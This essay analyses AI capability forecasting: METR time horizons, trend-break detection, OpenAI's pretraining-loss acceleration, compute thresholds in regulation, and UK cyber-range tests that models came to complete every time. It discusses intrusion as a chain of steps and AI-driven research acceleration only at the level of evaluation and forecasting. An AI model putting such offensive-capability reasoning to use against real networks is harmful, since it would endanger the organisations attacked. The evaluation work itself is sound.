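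METR staff disputed the low figure. For the latest model in Moss's first version, probably Claude Opus 4.5, one of them gave Moss's two results as about 110 and 5 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 42 minutes. Alexander Barry, a statistician who does some work for METR, agreed that a random task was the right one to use, but his own similar model gave results about twice METR's. Barry suspected that Moss had mistaken bad estimates of human time for real differences in difficulty, and recalled hearing that only 60% of METR's estimated times were within a factor of three of the measured time. In its March note, METR also stayed much closer to the published figures. It thought its 80% time horizons should perhaps rise by about 20%, though it couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 50% increase.

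The dispute affects forecast dates less than a 26-fold difference might suggest, though. That difference is 4.7 doublings. At the 4.3 months per doubling that Moss estimated for the straight trend, it should delay every crossing by about 20 months, and Moss's dates for 80% success are indeed 20 months apart at both thresholds. On the quadratic curve, the delay is only 10 or 11 months.

How a month is converted to hours can also change the threshold. Moss's dates for a one-month time horizon seem to count every hour in the month, about 730, rather than 167 working hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 56 minutes in February 2025. If time horizons doubled every 4.3 months from there, they would reach 167 hours in October 2027 and 730 hours in August 2028. The second date is much closer to Moss's September 2028. If Moss did use 730 hours, that choice makes the date about nine months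 later.

### How far the argument from fast growth goes

In April, according to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. Kokotajlo also shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. On a straight trend from METR's 42 minutes, the shorter doubling time brings the date forward by about 20 months, and the lower threshold brings it forward by another 6. The group's actual model is more complicated, but the example shows why a difference of a month and a half in the doubling time can matter more than a threefold difference in the threshold.

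Many disagreements about the threshold are much larger than tenfold. One work-month and 125 work-years differ by a factor of 1,500, and growing by that much would take three and a half years at a four-month doubling time or more than six years at a seven-month one. *METR Time Horizons* forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) made up a sizable share of spending on compute. The 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reported in November shows no such slowdown yet, but a slowdown could still delay reaching a threshold that is several years away.

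Thirteen months can also be a very large error compared with the wait. At the faster rate, going from 16 hours to one work-month takes 13.5 months. If the danger actually begins at a tenth of a work-month, 16.7 hours, models are already almost there. Faster growth shortens the error and the wait by the same proportion, so the error remains just as large a share of the warning a developer hoped to have.

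A different definition of success can change the drift as well as the threshold. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares AI models with the people who attempted METR's tasks, many of whom failed the long ones. It defines the time horizon as the longest task length at which a model is more reliable than those people. GPT-5's time horizon was 4.5 hours under this definition, compared with 2.3 hours under METR's 50% definition.

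The human-relative time horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's version doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. If both trends stay exponential, the first would reach one month in December 2026 and the second in November 2030. The earlier date is doubtful because METR has played down its data on human success rates, as the testers had little incentive to finish long tasks. With a hyperbolic curve, AI would overtake the measured human success rates at every task length in September 2026. Raising the assumed human success rate on 16-hour tasks from 22% to 80%, to allow for people being more reliable than the data suggest, delayed this only until April 2027. When the curve is steep enough, the exact threshold hardly affects the date, and the forecast depends on the choice of curve instead.

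The argument from fast growth also assumes that the danger grows at the same rate as the index. Naam found a 33-fold gap between benchmark-based time horizons and AI's work inside OpenAI. At four months per doubling, that work would be 20 months behind the benchmarks. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. If it doubled every seven months, for example, it would take almost three years to reach the benchmarks' current level.

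## How soon can a change in the trend be recognised?

Valuation ratios may have failed to predict returns after 1975 because their normal level changed. Martin Lettau and Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh tested this in *Reconciling the Return Predictability Evidence* (2008). US dividend yields fell far below their long-run average in the 1990s and stayed there. An ordinary regression assumes one average for the whole period, so it treated every later yield as unusually low and kept predicting poor returns. Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh let the average shift either once (in 1991) or twice (in 1954 and 1994) and compared each year's yield with the average for its own period. The adjusted yield predicted returns in-sample much better than the raw one, and its relationship with returns was stable over time.

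But they also found that an investor could hardly have used this at the time. Suppose the yield has averaged 4% for decades and now stands at 3%. If the average is still 4%, shares are expensive and returns should be poor. If the average has fallen to 2.5%, the same yield means that shares are cheap. The investor has to estimate the new average from the few years since the shift, and yields in neighbouring years tend to be similar. If, on average, 60% of the yield's gap from its new average carries over to the next year, ten years of yields give about as much information about that average as three independent readings. Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh concluded that uncertainty about the size of the shift harmed real-time forecasts more than uncertainty about its date.

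A capability index has no normal level to return to, so what matters is a change in its drift. The problem is otherwise the same. An analyst who sees a few high readings has to decide whether growth has sped up or the latest models scored high by chance.

### Searching for the date of a break

Testing for a structural break is simple if the analyst has chosen a date beforehand. They fit one line to the data before that date and another to the data after it, then check whether the slopes differ by more than about two standard errors.

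Usually, though, the analyst chooses the date by looking at the data. Trying every possible date and keeping the best one is like trying many predictors and reporting only the best, and it needs a similar correction. Donald Andrews calculated the corrected cutoffs for significance in 1993. For a change in one coefficient, with a search over the middle 70% of the sample, the difference at the best date must be about three standard errors rather than two. A difference of 2.5 standard errors is therefore significant only if the analyst chose the date before looking at the data.

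Andrews's cutoffs are for series without a trend, so testing for a bend in a rising line requires different cutoffs. An analyst can find them by simulating thousands of histories in which the drift never changes, searching each one for its best bend, and counting how often that bend fits as well as the one in the actual data. The simulated noise has to be realistic, because if a good month raises the index permanently, a few good months in a row look just like a faster drift, and a search will often find a bend where there is none.

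### A worked example of the delay

Suppose an index has been rising by 8 points a year and suddenly starts rising by 15. Monthly surprises have a standard deviation of 1 point and lasting effects. The change adds 7/12, or 0.58, points a month. After *m* months the index is on average 0.58*m* points above its old path, while luck alone would typically have moved it √*m* points away. The expected gap reaches *z* standard deviations after

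*m = (zσ/δ)²*

months, where σ is the standard deviation of the monthly surprises and δ is the change in monthly drift. A gap of two standard deviations takes 12 months and a gap of three takes 26. Even then the analyst has only about an even chance of having seen a gap that large, since luck can hide the change as easily as exaggerate it. A change in drift half as large takes four times as long to detect.

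The formula assumes the analyst knows the old drift exactly. If they estimated it from 24 months of data, the variance of the gap is *m* + *m*²/24 instead of *m*, and the expected gap takes 23 months to reach two standard deviations. It never reaches three, because the error from estimating the old drift accumulates in proportion to *m*, as the expected gap does.

A threshold 30 points above the index on the day of the change would be 45 months away at the old drift but only 24 at the new one. The expected gap reaches two standard deviations one month before the crossing. A developer who needs a year to prepare safeguards would have to act in month 12, when the expected gap is only 1.65 standard deviations. Chance alone produces a gap that large about 5% of the time at a single check, and more often for someone who checks every month. If the scatter were only measurement error, detection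 would be faster, because the errors wouldn't accumulate.

### The acceleration of 2024

The invented numbers are close to a real case. Epoch AI searched for a break in the ECI trend using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which had set a record. It tried 5,000 dates, each time fitting two lines that had to meet at that date. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after.

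The evidence for a bend is fairly good. Epoch AI's figures imply that the bent line's squared error was about 40% smaller than the straight line's. The bent line also did better on two standard scores that penalise extra parameters. Both scores count the date of the bend as a parameter, which partly allows for the search for the best-fitting date. When Epoch AI resampled the record-setting models, the bent line did better on the stricter score about 80% of the time. The date is much less certain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times.

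The usual explanation for the acceleration is the arrival of reasoning models, but OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, after the whole of that interval. The method may be responsible for the mismatch. It fits two lines that have to meet, so it can't show a sudden jump and will tend to put the break too early if there was one. In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to record-setting reasoning models, which gained 14 points a year, and to other record-setting models, which gained 6. On the day o1-preview came out, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other one. Extended backwards, the two lines meet in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model was available.

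The date is no clearer in METR's data. Epoch AI found a speed-up of about 40% starting in October 2024, whereas Korenblit's best-fitting bend was in early 2024. The time-horizon scale could explain part of an early bend. Nguyen and Fithian showed that 30-minute tasks are hardly harder for AI than 2-minute ones, so steady progress would have looked fast as the best measured time horizon rose from about 9 minutes in November 2023 to 30 minutes in October 2024. But progress should then have looked slower above 30 minutes, and it didn't.

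METR raised the possibility of an acceleration in March 2025, five months after the October 2024 date and 11 months after the April 2024 one. Firmer evidence took longer to arrive. Epoch AI's search used data up to December 2025, 20 months after the break it found. METR (2026) published the faster trend from its enlarged task suite on 29 January 2026. Epoch AI's comparison, which found an acceleration on three of four measures, followed in April 2026, two years after the estimated break. A forecast that kept using the old rate until December 2025 would have been nearly 12 ECI points too low by then. That is more than two doublings of the time horizon, using the conversion Epoch AI gave when it launched the index.

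### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models that it had trained since GPT-3.5, a series outsiders had never seen (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). OpenAI had measured all the models on the same held-out text from its own codebase. Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two lines to the series in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

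Loss is an average of logarithms, so these rates can be converted into changes in probability. A fall of 0.022 means the typical probability a model gives to the correct next fragment rises by about 2%, say from 50% to 51%. A fall of 0.156 means a rise of about 17%, from 50% to 58%. At the new rate, loss falls as far in seven months as it did in four years at the old one.

The estimated size of the change depends on how the trend lines are drawn. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's estimates range from a fourfold to a tenfold speed-up. Loss also didn't fall smoothly across the earlier models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model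 from February 2025, did about as well as GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The steady improvement began only with GPT-5.3.

Outsiders learned of this break about nine months after it happened, much sooner than in 2024. Most of the delay came from OpenAI keeping the data private, since the company could have seen each reading as soon as it had trained the model. A change of slope this large is easy to notice but hard to explain, and a forecast depends on the explanation.

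### Why loss might have started falling faster

The most worrying explanation is that research itself has sped up, partly because AI now does some of it. Improvements would then keep coming at the new rate or faster. METR had already judged that AI had probably caused most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, so a similar change at OpenAI wouldn't be surprising.

A less dramatic possibility is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as the product of two years of research. gw puts five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months,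 so OpenAI would have had time to scale up further using computing power it had not yet put into pretraining. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

A catch-up can look like an acceleration. Suppose research allows loss to fall by 0.04 a year, but a company releases no better base model for two years and then catches up completely over the next nine months. Loss falls by 2.75 × 0.04 = 0.11 in those nine months, or about 0.15 a year, although the pace of research never changed. After that, the rate returns to 0.04 a year.

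There is independent evidence of a pause, though its cause is less clear. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, who thought companies had stopped scaling up pretraining because training models to reason was, for a while, a much cheaper way to improve them. If he was right, OpenAI paused by choice rather than because it had failed, but the later catch-up would look the same in either case.

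The shape of the curve could also be an artefact of measurement, a concern that Mowshowitz attributes to the philosopher Toby Ord. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into fragments between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not allow for this. Suppose a model predicts a passage of 250 fragments with an average loss of 0.8 per fragment, for a total of 200. If a new scheme splits the same passage into 200 longer fragments and the model predicts it equally well, the average loss rises to 1.0. A change like this would have hidden some real progress in 2024 and made the early part of the curve too flat. It wouldn't explain a steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the scheme again.

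The choice of text could matter more. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions the share of code in the training data as one of the unglamorous things companies still adjust to improve pretraining. OpenAI's test text is all code, so if the company used more code to train its 2026 models, their loss on this test would fall faster than their loss on other text.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, includes Anthropic's own loss curve, which provides a partial check. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's curve was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. That fits OpenAI catching up after a pause, but such a pause can't explain the smaller acceleration at Anthropic.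 The two companies used different test texts, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared, not their levels.

### Why the ECI shows no matching break

If models had suddenly become much better at their basic task, we might expect benchmark scores to rise faster too. METR found no early-2026 break in the trend of either the ECI or the METR Capability Index, the combined score that Kinniment and colleagues used in their November update.

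On 5 December three METR researchers proposed an explanation, which Techkoll summarised. Models differ in how well they turn extra output, such as long written reasoning, into better answers. Both indices let models write at length, so progress in this skill can raise scores while pretraining loss hardly moves. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

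The balance between the two kinds of progress may have shifted over time. If better use of output added 12 points to ECI in 2025 and pretraining added 2, and in 2026 they added 5 and 9 respectively, the index would rise by 14 points in both years. METR's researchers offered such a shift as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than METR's reports. The hypothesis requires the slowdown in one kind of progress to nearly cancel the speed-up in the other. That would be quite a coincidence, though less of one if a company moves staff and computing power from one to the other.

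Alternatively, the ECI may have sped up, but by too little to detect yet. If random changes are typically 1 point a month, they typically move the index by 3 points over nine months. Even if growth had risen from 14 to 21 points a year in February, the expected gap from the old trend by November would be less than two standard deviations. The lack of a visible break therefore rules out only a very large acceleration in benchmark scores.

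### One industry trend or several company trends

A trend in the industry's best score can also mislead because the company that holds the record changes. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous LessWrong thread opened in 2024, responded to METR's November findings by looking at each company separately. It attributes the 2024 acceleration to OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up that year, but their scores began rising roughly twice as fast in late 2025. Each company sped up once and then led the industry for a time, so the two accelerations did not combine to make the industry's progress four times as fast.

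nostalgebraist's explanation is that both companies got the same one-time boost from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and Anthropic got it later. Nobody credited the 2024 acceleration to AI agents doing research, because agents weren't good enough then. On this view there is no need to credit them with the second one.

The rates below are a rough check based on Epoch AI's September scores. Each is the difference between two models' scores divided by the time between their releases.

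| Company | From | To | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini (September 2024) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 15 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (August 2025) | GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 17 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 (July 2023) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 11 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 13 |
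| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 22 |

The pattern broadly supports nostalgebraist's view. OpenAI's rate hardly changed after GPT-5, and Anthropic's rose much more in the last period than in 2024. But these rates are uncertain. GPT-4's score has a 90% interval more than nine points wide, so OpenAI's early growth could easily have been faster than 2 points a year. Anthropic's rate of 22 points a year depends heavily on one model, Fable 5. If the last period ends instead with Claude Opus 4.8, released twelve days earlier, the rate is 16.

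METR had better data, including scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that METR measured the acceleration on Anthropic's internal index, the AECI, and cautioned that the cause was uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that the comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025 and that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. If AI is speeding up research, the gains could compound, because faster progress lets companies build better AI systems for doing research. A one-time boost from reinforcement learning would instead leave a faster but steady trend.

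dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data also fit a sudden jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a smaller change in slope is harder to rule out. Any distant threshold would then be crossed later than if the slope had changed more and there had been no jump, because a jump raises the index only once.

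Evidence from outside the indices is mixed. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex project merged very demanding code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier, which suggests that AI was helping. But *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) cites figures from OpenAI showing that its researchers' use of AI had grown about tenfold since July while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 argues that if AI had doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, OpenAI should be seeing something similar. The number of experiments is an imperfect measure, since researchers short of computing power might use AI to choose better experiments instead of running more.

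*How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a METR analysis from August, looked for faster progress in seven public records of algorithmic efficiency, including those for the chess program Stockfish and a contest to train a small language model quickly. None showed a clear change in slope, though AI had contributed to two of them. Discovery of software vulnerabilities and new mathematics had sped up noticeably. So AI can accelerate some kinds of discovery, but by August it hadn't visibly accelerated gains in algorithmic efficiency, which more closely resemble the work of making AI models more efficient.

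### Data that would settle the question

The most useful missing chart, which Raschka asked for, would plot OpenAI's loss against training compute instead of release date. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as the earlier ones, OpenAI only trained bigger models. If they have a much lower loss for the same compute, its methods improved. To distinguish faster research from two years of saved-up improvements, OpenAI would also have to say when it made each improvement, not just when it first released a model that used it.

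OpenAI could easily test for an artefact. It could divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of fragments, which would remove the effect of the splitting scheme, and repeat the measurement on larger samples of prose, mathematics and other companies' code. A fall in loss that appeared only on OpenAI's own code would be much weaker evidence of general progress.

Researchers could also test METR's explanation for the missing break in the ECI by rerunning old and new OpenAI models with the same tight limit on output. This would remove most of the gain from long reasoning, so if the explanation is right, scores should rise faster from early 2026, as loss fell faster.

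Other companies' progress could help distinguish between the explanations for Anthropic's acceleration. If the cause was reinforcement learning, each developer should speed up once, soon after greatly increasing its compute for reinforcement learning. If the cause was AI doing research, the timing should instead follow the use of capable agents, and OpenAI should speed up a second time. Public ECI scores could show whether that happens, but the companies would have to disclose how much compute they spent on reinforcement learning.

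Future models will also help distinguish a catch-up from faster research. OpenAI's loss should soon go back to falling slowly if the company was catching up, but keep falling quickly if research has sped up. A company trains only a few new base models a year, however, so this test could easily take another year. If research has sped up, capabilities would be growing at the faster rate throughout that year.

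## Why does a capability indicator not show where danger begins?

Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling by about 0.156 a year since February. At that pace, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in four to five months and reach 0.68 in about six. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The trend gives a rough date for reaching a given loss, but someone still has to work out what a model with that loss could do and whether any of it would be dangerous.

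In symbols, let *x(t)* be the indicator's value at date *t*, and let *g(x)* be the chance that a model with the value *x* succeeds at some dangerous task. Then

*chance of success at date t = g(x(t))*

Extrapolating a trend gives only *x(t)*. The other function, *g*, has to come from tests of the dangerous task itself or from a theory of how the task depends on general capability.

Pachocki gives some points on *g* for OpenAI's models. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. But people matched abilities to these losses after seeing what the models could do. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which points on OpenAI's chart.

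### How a steady gain can produce a sudden ability

Lewis's point about ten-step tasks applies to danger as well, because many dangerous tasks are chains of steps. An intruder in a company network has to find a way in, steal a password, move to another machine and so on, and one failure can end the attack. If a task has *n* independent steps and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, then

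*chance of success = pⁿ*

Suppose that a model's error rate on single steps halves with every 5 points on a capability index. These invented figures show what happens to longer tasks:

| Index | One step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 92% | 43% | 0.02% |
| 145 | 96% | 66% | 1.7% |
| 150 | 98% | 82% | 13% |
| 155 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 160 | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |
| 165 | 99.75% | 98% | 78% |

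If the index rises by 15 points a year, it takes a year to go from 145 to 160. In that year the single-step score rises from 96% to 99.5%, which looks like a benchmark nearing its maximum score, while the success rate on the 100-step task rises from one in 60 to three in five.

An evaluator who tried the long task ten times at an index of 145 would have an 84% chance of seeing no successes, which would leave no success rate to extrapolate. Recording how many steps each attempt completes would help, because the average rises visibly, long before the first complete success. Attempts complete about 24 steps on average before failing when each step has a 96% chance of success, compared with about 11 when the chance is 92%.

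In real tasks, agents notice and fix some of their mistakes. If a model fixes half its errors, its effective error rate halves, which is equivalent to a gain of 5 index points in the example. Nobody knows how many steps (*n*) a real attack takes, but this uncertainty has a fairly small effect on the timing. Each doubling of *n* roughly cancels one halving of the error rate, so it delays a given chance of success by 5 points, or four months.

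It is harder to decide which chance of success counts as dangerous. An attacker who can try *k* times, each with a probability *s* of success, succeeds at least once with probability

*1 − (1 − s)ᵏ*

With *s* at 1.7% and 40 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 49%. Someone who can retry easily and unnoticed may therefore be dangerous with a model at 145, a year before the same model family reaches 61% on a single attempt. An attacker with only one chance has to wait for the later model. The threshold depends on both the model and the attacker's circumstances, which no capability index includes.

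### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about sudden jumps in ability in 2022 and 2023. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the small models. On one set of arithmetic problems, the scores of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations.

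Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often created the jump. If an answer has four digits and only an exact match counts, a model that gets three right scores zero. The *pⁿ* calculation applies here too, with each digit as a step. When the researchers gave partial credit, the same models improved smoothly.

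The reply helped forecasters because it meant that a smooth quantity often lay beneath an all-or-nothing score. It helped less with judging danger, where the all-or-nothing score is usually the one that matters, because an attack that fails at the last step may do little harm.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, studied emergence by pretraining loss instead of model size. Models of different sizes performed alike on the tests once they had reached the same loss. On some tests, they did no better than guessing until loss fell below a certain value, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Loss is therefore a better guide to performance than size, at least among models that share the same training text and design. But researchers could locate that value for a given test only after some models had passed it.

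### Predicting test scores from scale

Researchers usually predict a benchmark score in two stages. They predict loss from compute, then the score from loss, and errors in the first stage carry over into the second.

The second stage is also less predictable than it looks, because loss depends on the probability of the correct text, while a multiple-choice score also depends on how probable the wrong answers are. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and the three wrong ones 40%, 20% and 10%. It picks the 40% answer and scores zero. A better model gives the right answer 38%. If the strongest wrong answer has dropped to 36%, the better model scores a point, but if it has risen to 42%, the model scores zero, even though the right answer's probability rose by the same amount in both cases.

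Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, leave loss out and predict the score directly from the training budget. When they held the ratio of training text to model size fixed, a simple power law described accuracy on several popular benchmarks:

*−ln(accuracy) = A / Kᵅ*

Here *K* is training compute, and *A* and *α* are constants for the benchmark. They report that this direct method extrapolates better than the two-stage one.

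If ten times as much compute halves the left-hand side, a model with 1% accuracy improves to 10%, 32%, 56% and 75% with successive tenfold increases in compute. The formula also works for tasks that require a chain of steps. The logarithm of *pⁿ* is *n* times the logarithm of *p*, so a task with ten times as many steps has an *A* ten times as large. A jump from rare to routine success can therefore be quite predictable, contrary to what many people concluded from the emergence debate.

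However, the forecaster needs small models that succeed often enough to measure. At 1% accuracy, it takes about a thousand attempts to see ten successes. Running that many attempts is easy with multiple-choice questions but usually infeasible with a simulated attack that takes hours. The law also describes how scores change with scale under one training recipe, and developers have been changing the recipe.

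### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the clearest evidence on this question alongside the company's loss curve. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures comparing pretraining loss with scores on Anthropic's AECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
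| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, yet the strongest scores 22 AECI points higher than the weakest. If AECI points are about the same size as ECI points, that gap equals about 17 months of progress at the pace Epoch AI found after early 2024. GPT-4.5 has only the third-highest score of the four models even though it has the lowest loss, so someone who ranked them by loss would have wrongly expected it to be the most capable.

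Anthropic's models show the same thing on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. If some danger had begun at a score of 140, pretraining loss would have barely changed as Anthropic crossed the threshold.

The difference comes mostly from reinforcement learning, which leaves pretraining loss almost unchanged. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's capabilities but not a maximum. The figures fit this, since the lowest score at a loss of 0.90 is 127 and GPT-4.5, with its lower loss, scored 137. But four models are very few for estimating a minimum, and a developer who wants to rule out a danger needs to know the maximum.

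Kaplan argues that changes in how a company trains a model could also raise the measured loss without making the model weaker, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). This matters most if a low loss carries a penalty.

Pachocki concedes that a model's written-out reasoning does not lower its perplexity, according to overfeed.news. Long reasoning is much of what separates o1 and o3 from GPT-4o, so by his account perplexity misses one of the main sources of recent progress.

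Even so, Pachocki has a reasonable case for watching loss. He argues that the many methods developers use after pretraining mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, and that progress on prediction is therefore central to progress in AI (Pachocki). Raschka points out that loss doesn't measure success at tasks, but finds it fascinating how well loss tracks the performance people perceive in real use. Lorica notes that loss has remained informative while many benchmarks became too easy. Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

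Loss is also probably a better indicator than compute. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who argued this because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently, which shows up in loss but not in a count of operations.

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of Kaplan's post, describes an unreleased Anthropic model from November with a much lower loss than its predecessors. Its capability score was well above that of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. A large fall in loss is therefore a good reason to test a model soon, though the three Sonnet models show why testing shouldn't be delayed just because the curve is flat.

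### What a legal limit on compute can catch

Laws mostly use training compute, which is further removed from danger than loss is. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) observed that US, EU, UK and Chinese efforts to regulate frontier AI largely assumed that bigger pretraining runs were how models would become more capable. Caputo thought pretraining might be reaching a limit as companies turned to reasoning instead. OpenAI's 2026 loss figures are evidence against such a limit, but the problem for the laws remains.

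According to an essay by Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind, pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, and more pretraining reliably meant a more capable model. Reasoning training broke this link. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and o1 scored 77% at its highest reasoning setting. Epoch AI guesses that o1 was built on GPT-4o and that the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute.

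A hypothetical model pretrained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations would reach 9.9 × 10²⁴ if reasoning training added a tenth, which is still under the EU's limit of 10²⁵. The same legal rules would apply before and after the extra training, although the model might have gained as much capability as o1 did.

Some compute doesn't enter the total. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, and current rules typically count only the small model's training. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. If a modern model could match that ratio, which is far from certain, a teacher trained with 10²⁶ operations could have a student trained with 3 × 10²⁴. Tools add more capability after training. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a model much better at programming by giving it access to files and other software.

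Efficiency gains also weaken the limit. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and fall below the EU's threshold after about 15 months.

Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Faisal). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that many took far fewer (cited in 机器之心). The revoked US executive order had the same cutoff, so its reporting requirement would have missed most of these models. The disclosure does not show how many also fall below the EU's lower cutoff.

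Defenders of compute limits, such as Heim and Koessler, can accept nearly all of this because they want to use the limits to pick out models for closer scrutiny, which requires much less accuracy than signalling danger. Epoch AI makes the same defence and adds that compute figures are comparable across companies. The companies that spend the most will also probably continue to produce the most capable models.

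It makes sense to set the compute limit low, because a false alarm leads to an extra round of testing, while a miss may leave a dangerous model untested. Regulators could then lower the limit on a schedule as efficiency improves. Epoch AI doubts that this would be enough, because the training process keeps changing and nobody knows how much each kind of compute contributes. If the compute counted under the rules comes to account for only a small share of a model's capability, it will no longer identify even frontier models. Epoch AI suggests combining compute with other evaluations, which would at least give regulators a second way to notice a strong model trained with little compute.

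### A cyber test that went from never to always

Evaluators can test for danger instead of inferring it from an index. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, does this by having models try to break into simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitated a small, weakly defended company, and AISI then built harder ranges.

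The hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. Earlier ranges had a weak path for the model to find, but this one had stronger security and no deliberate way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results. The table also includes ECI scores for two of the models, taken from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

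| Model | ECI | Runs that broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A model that never broke in and one that always did were four ECI points apart, which is about three months of progress at the pace of 2024 and 2025. A four-point gain would raise a model's score from about 40% to 60% on ARC-AGI, one of the steeper benchmarks in the index, or from 46% to 54% on WeirdML.

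The small number of runs could exaggerate the contrast. A model that succeeds in all eleven runs could have a true success rate as low as 76%, and if Sol had failed all of, say, ten attempts, its true rate could still have been as high as 26%. But even if success on the range rose only from 26% to 76% over four points, that rise would be more than twice as steep as the one on ARC-AGI.

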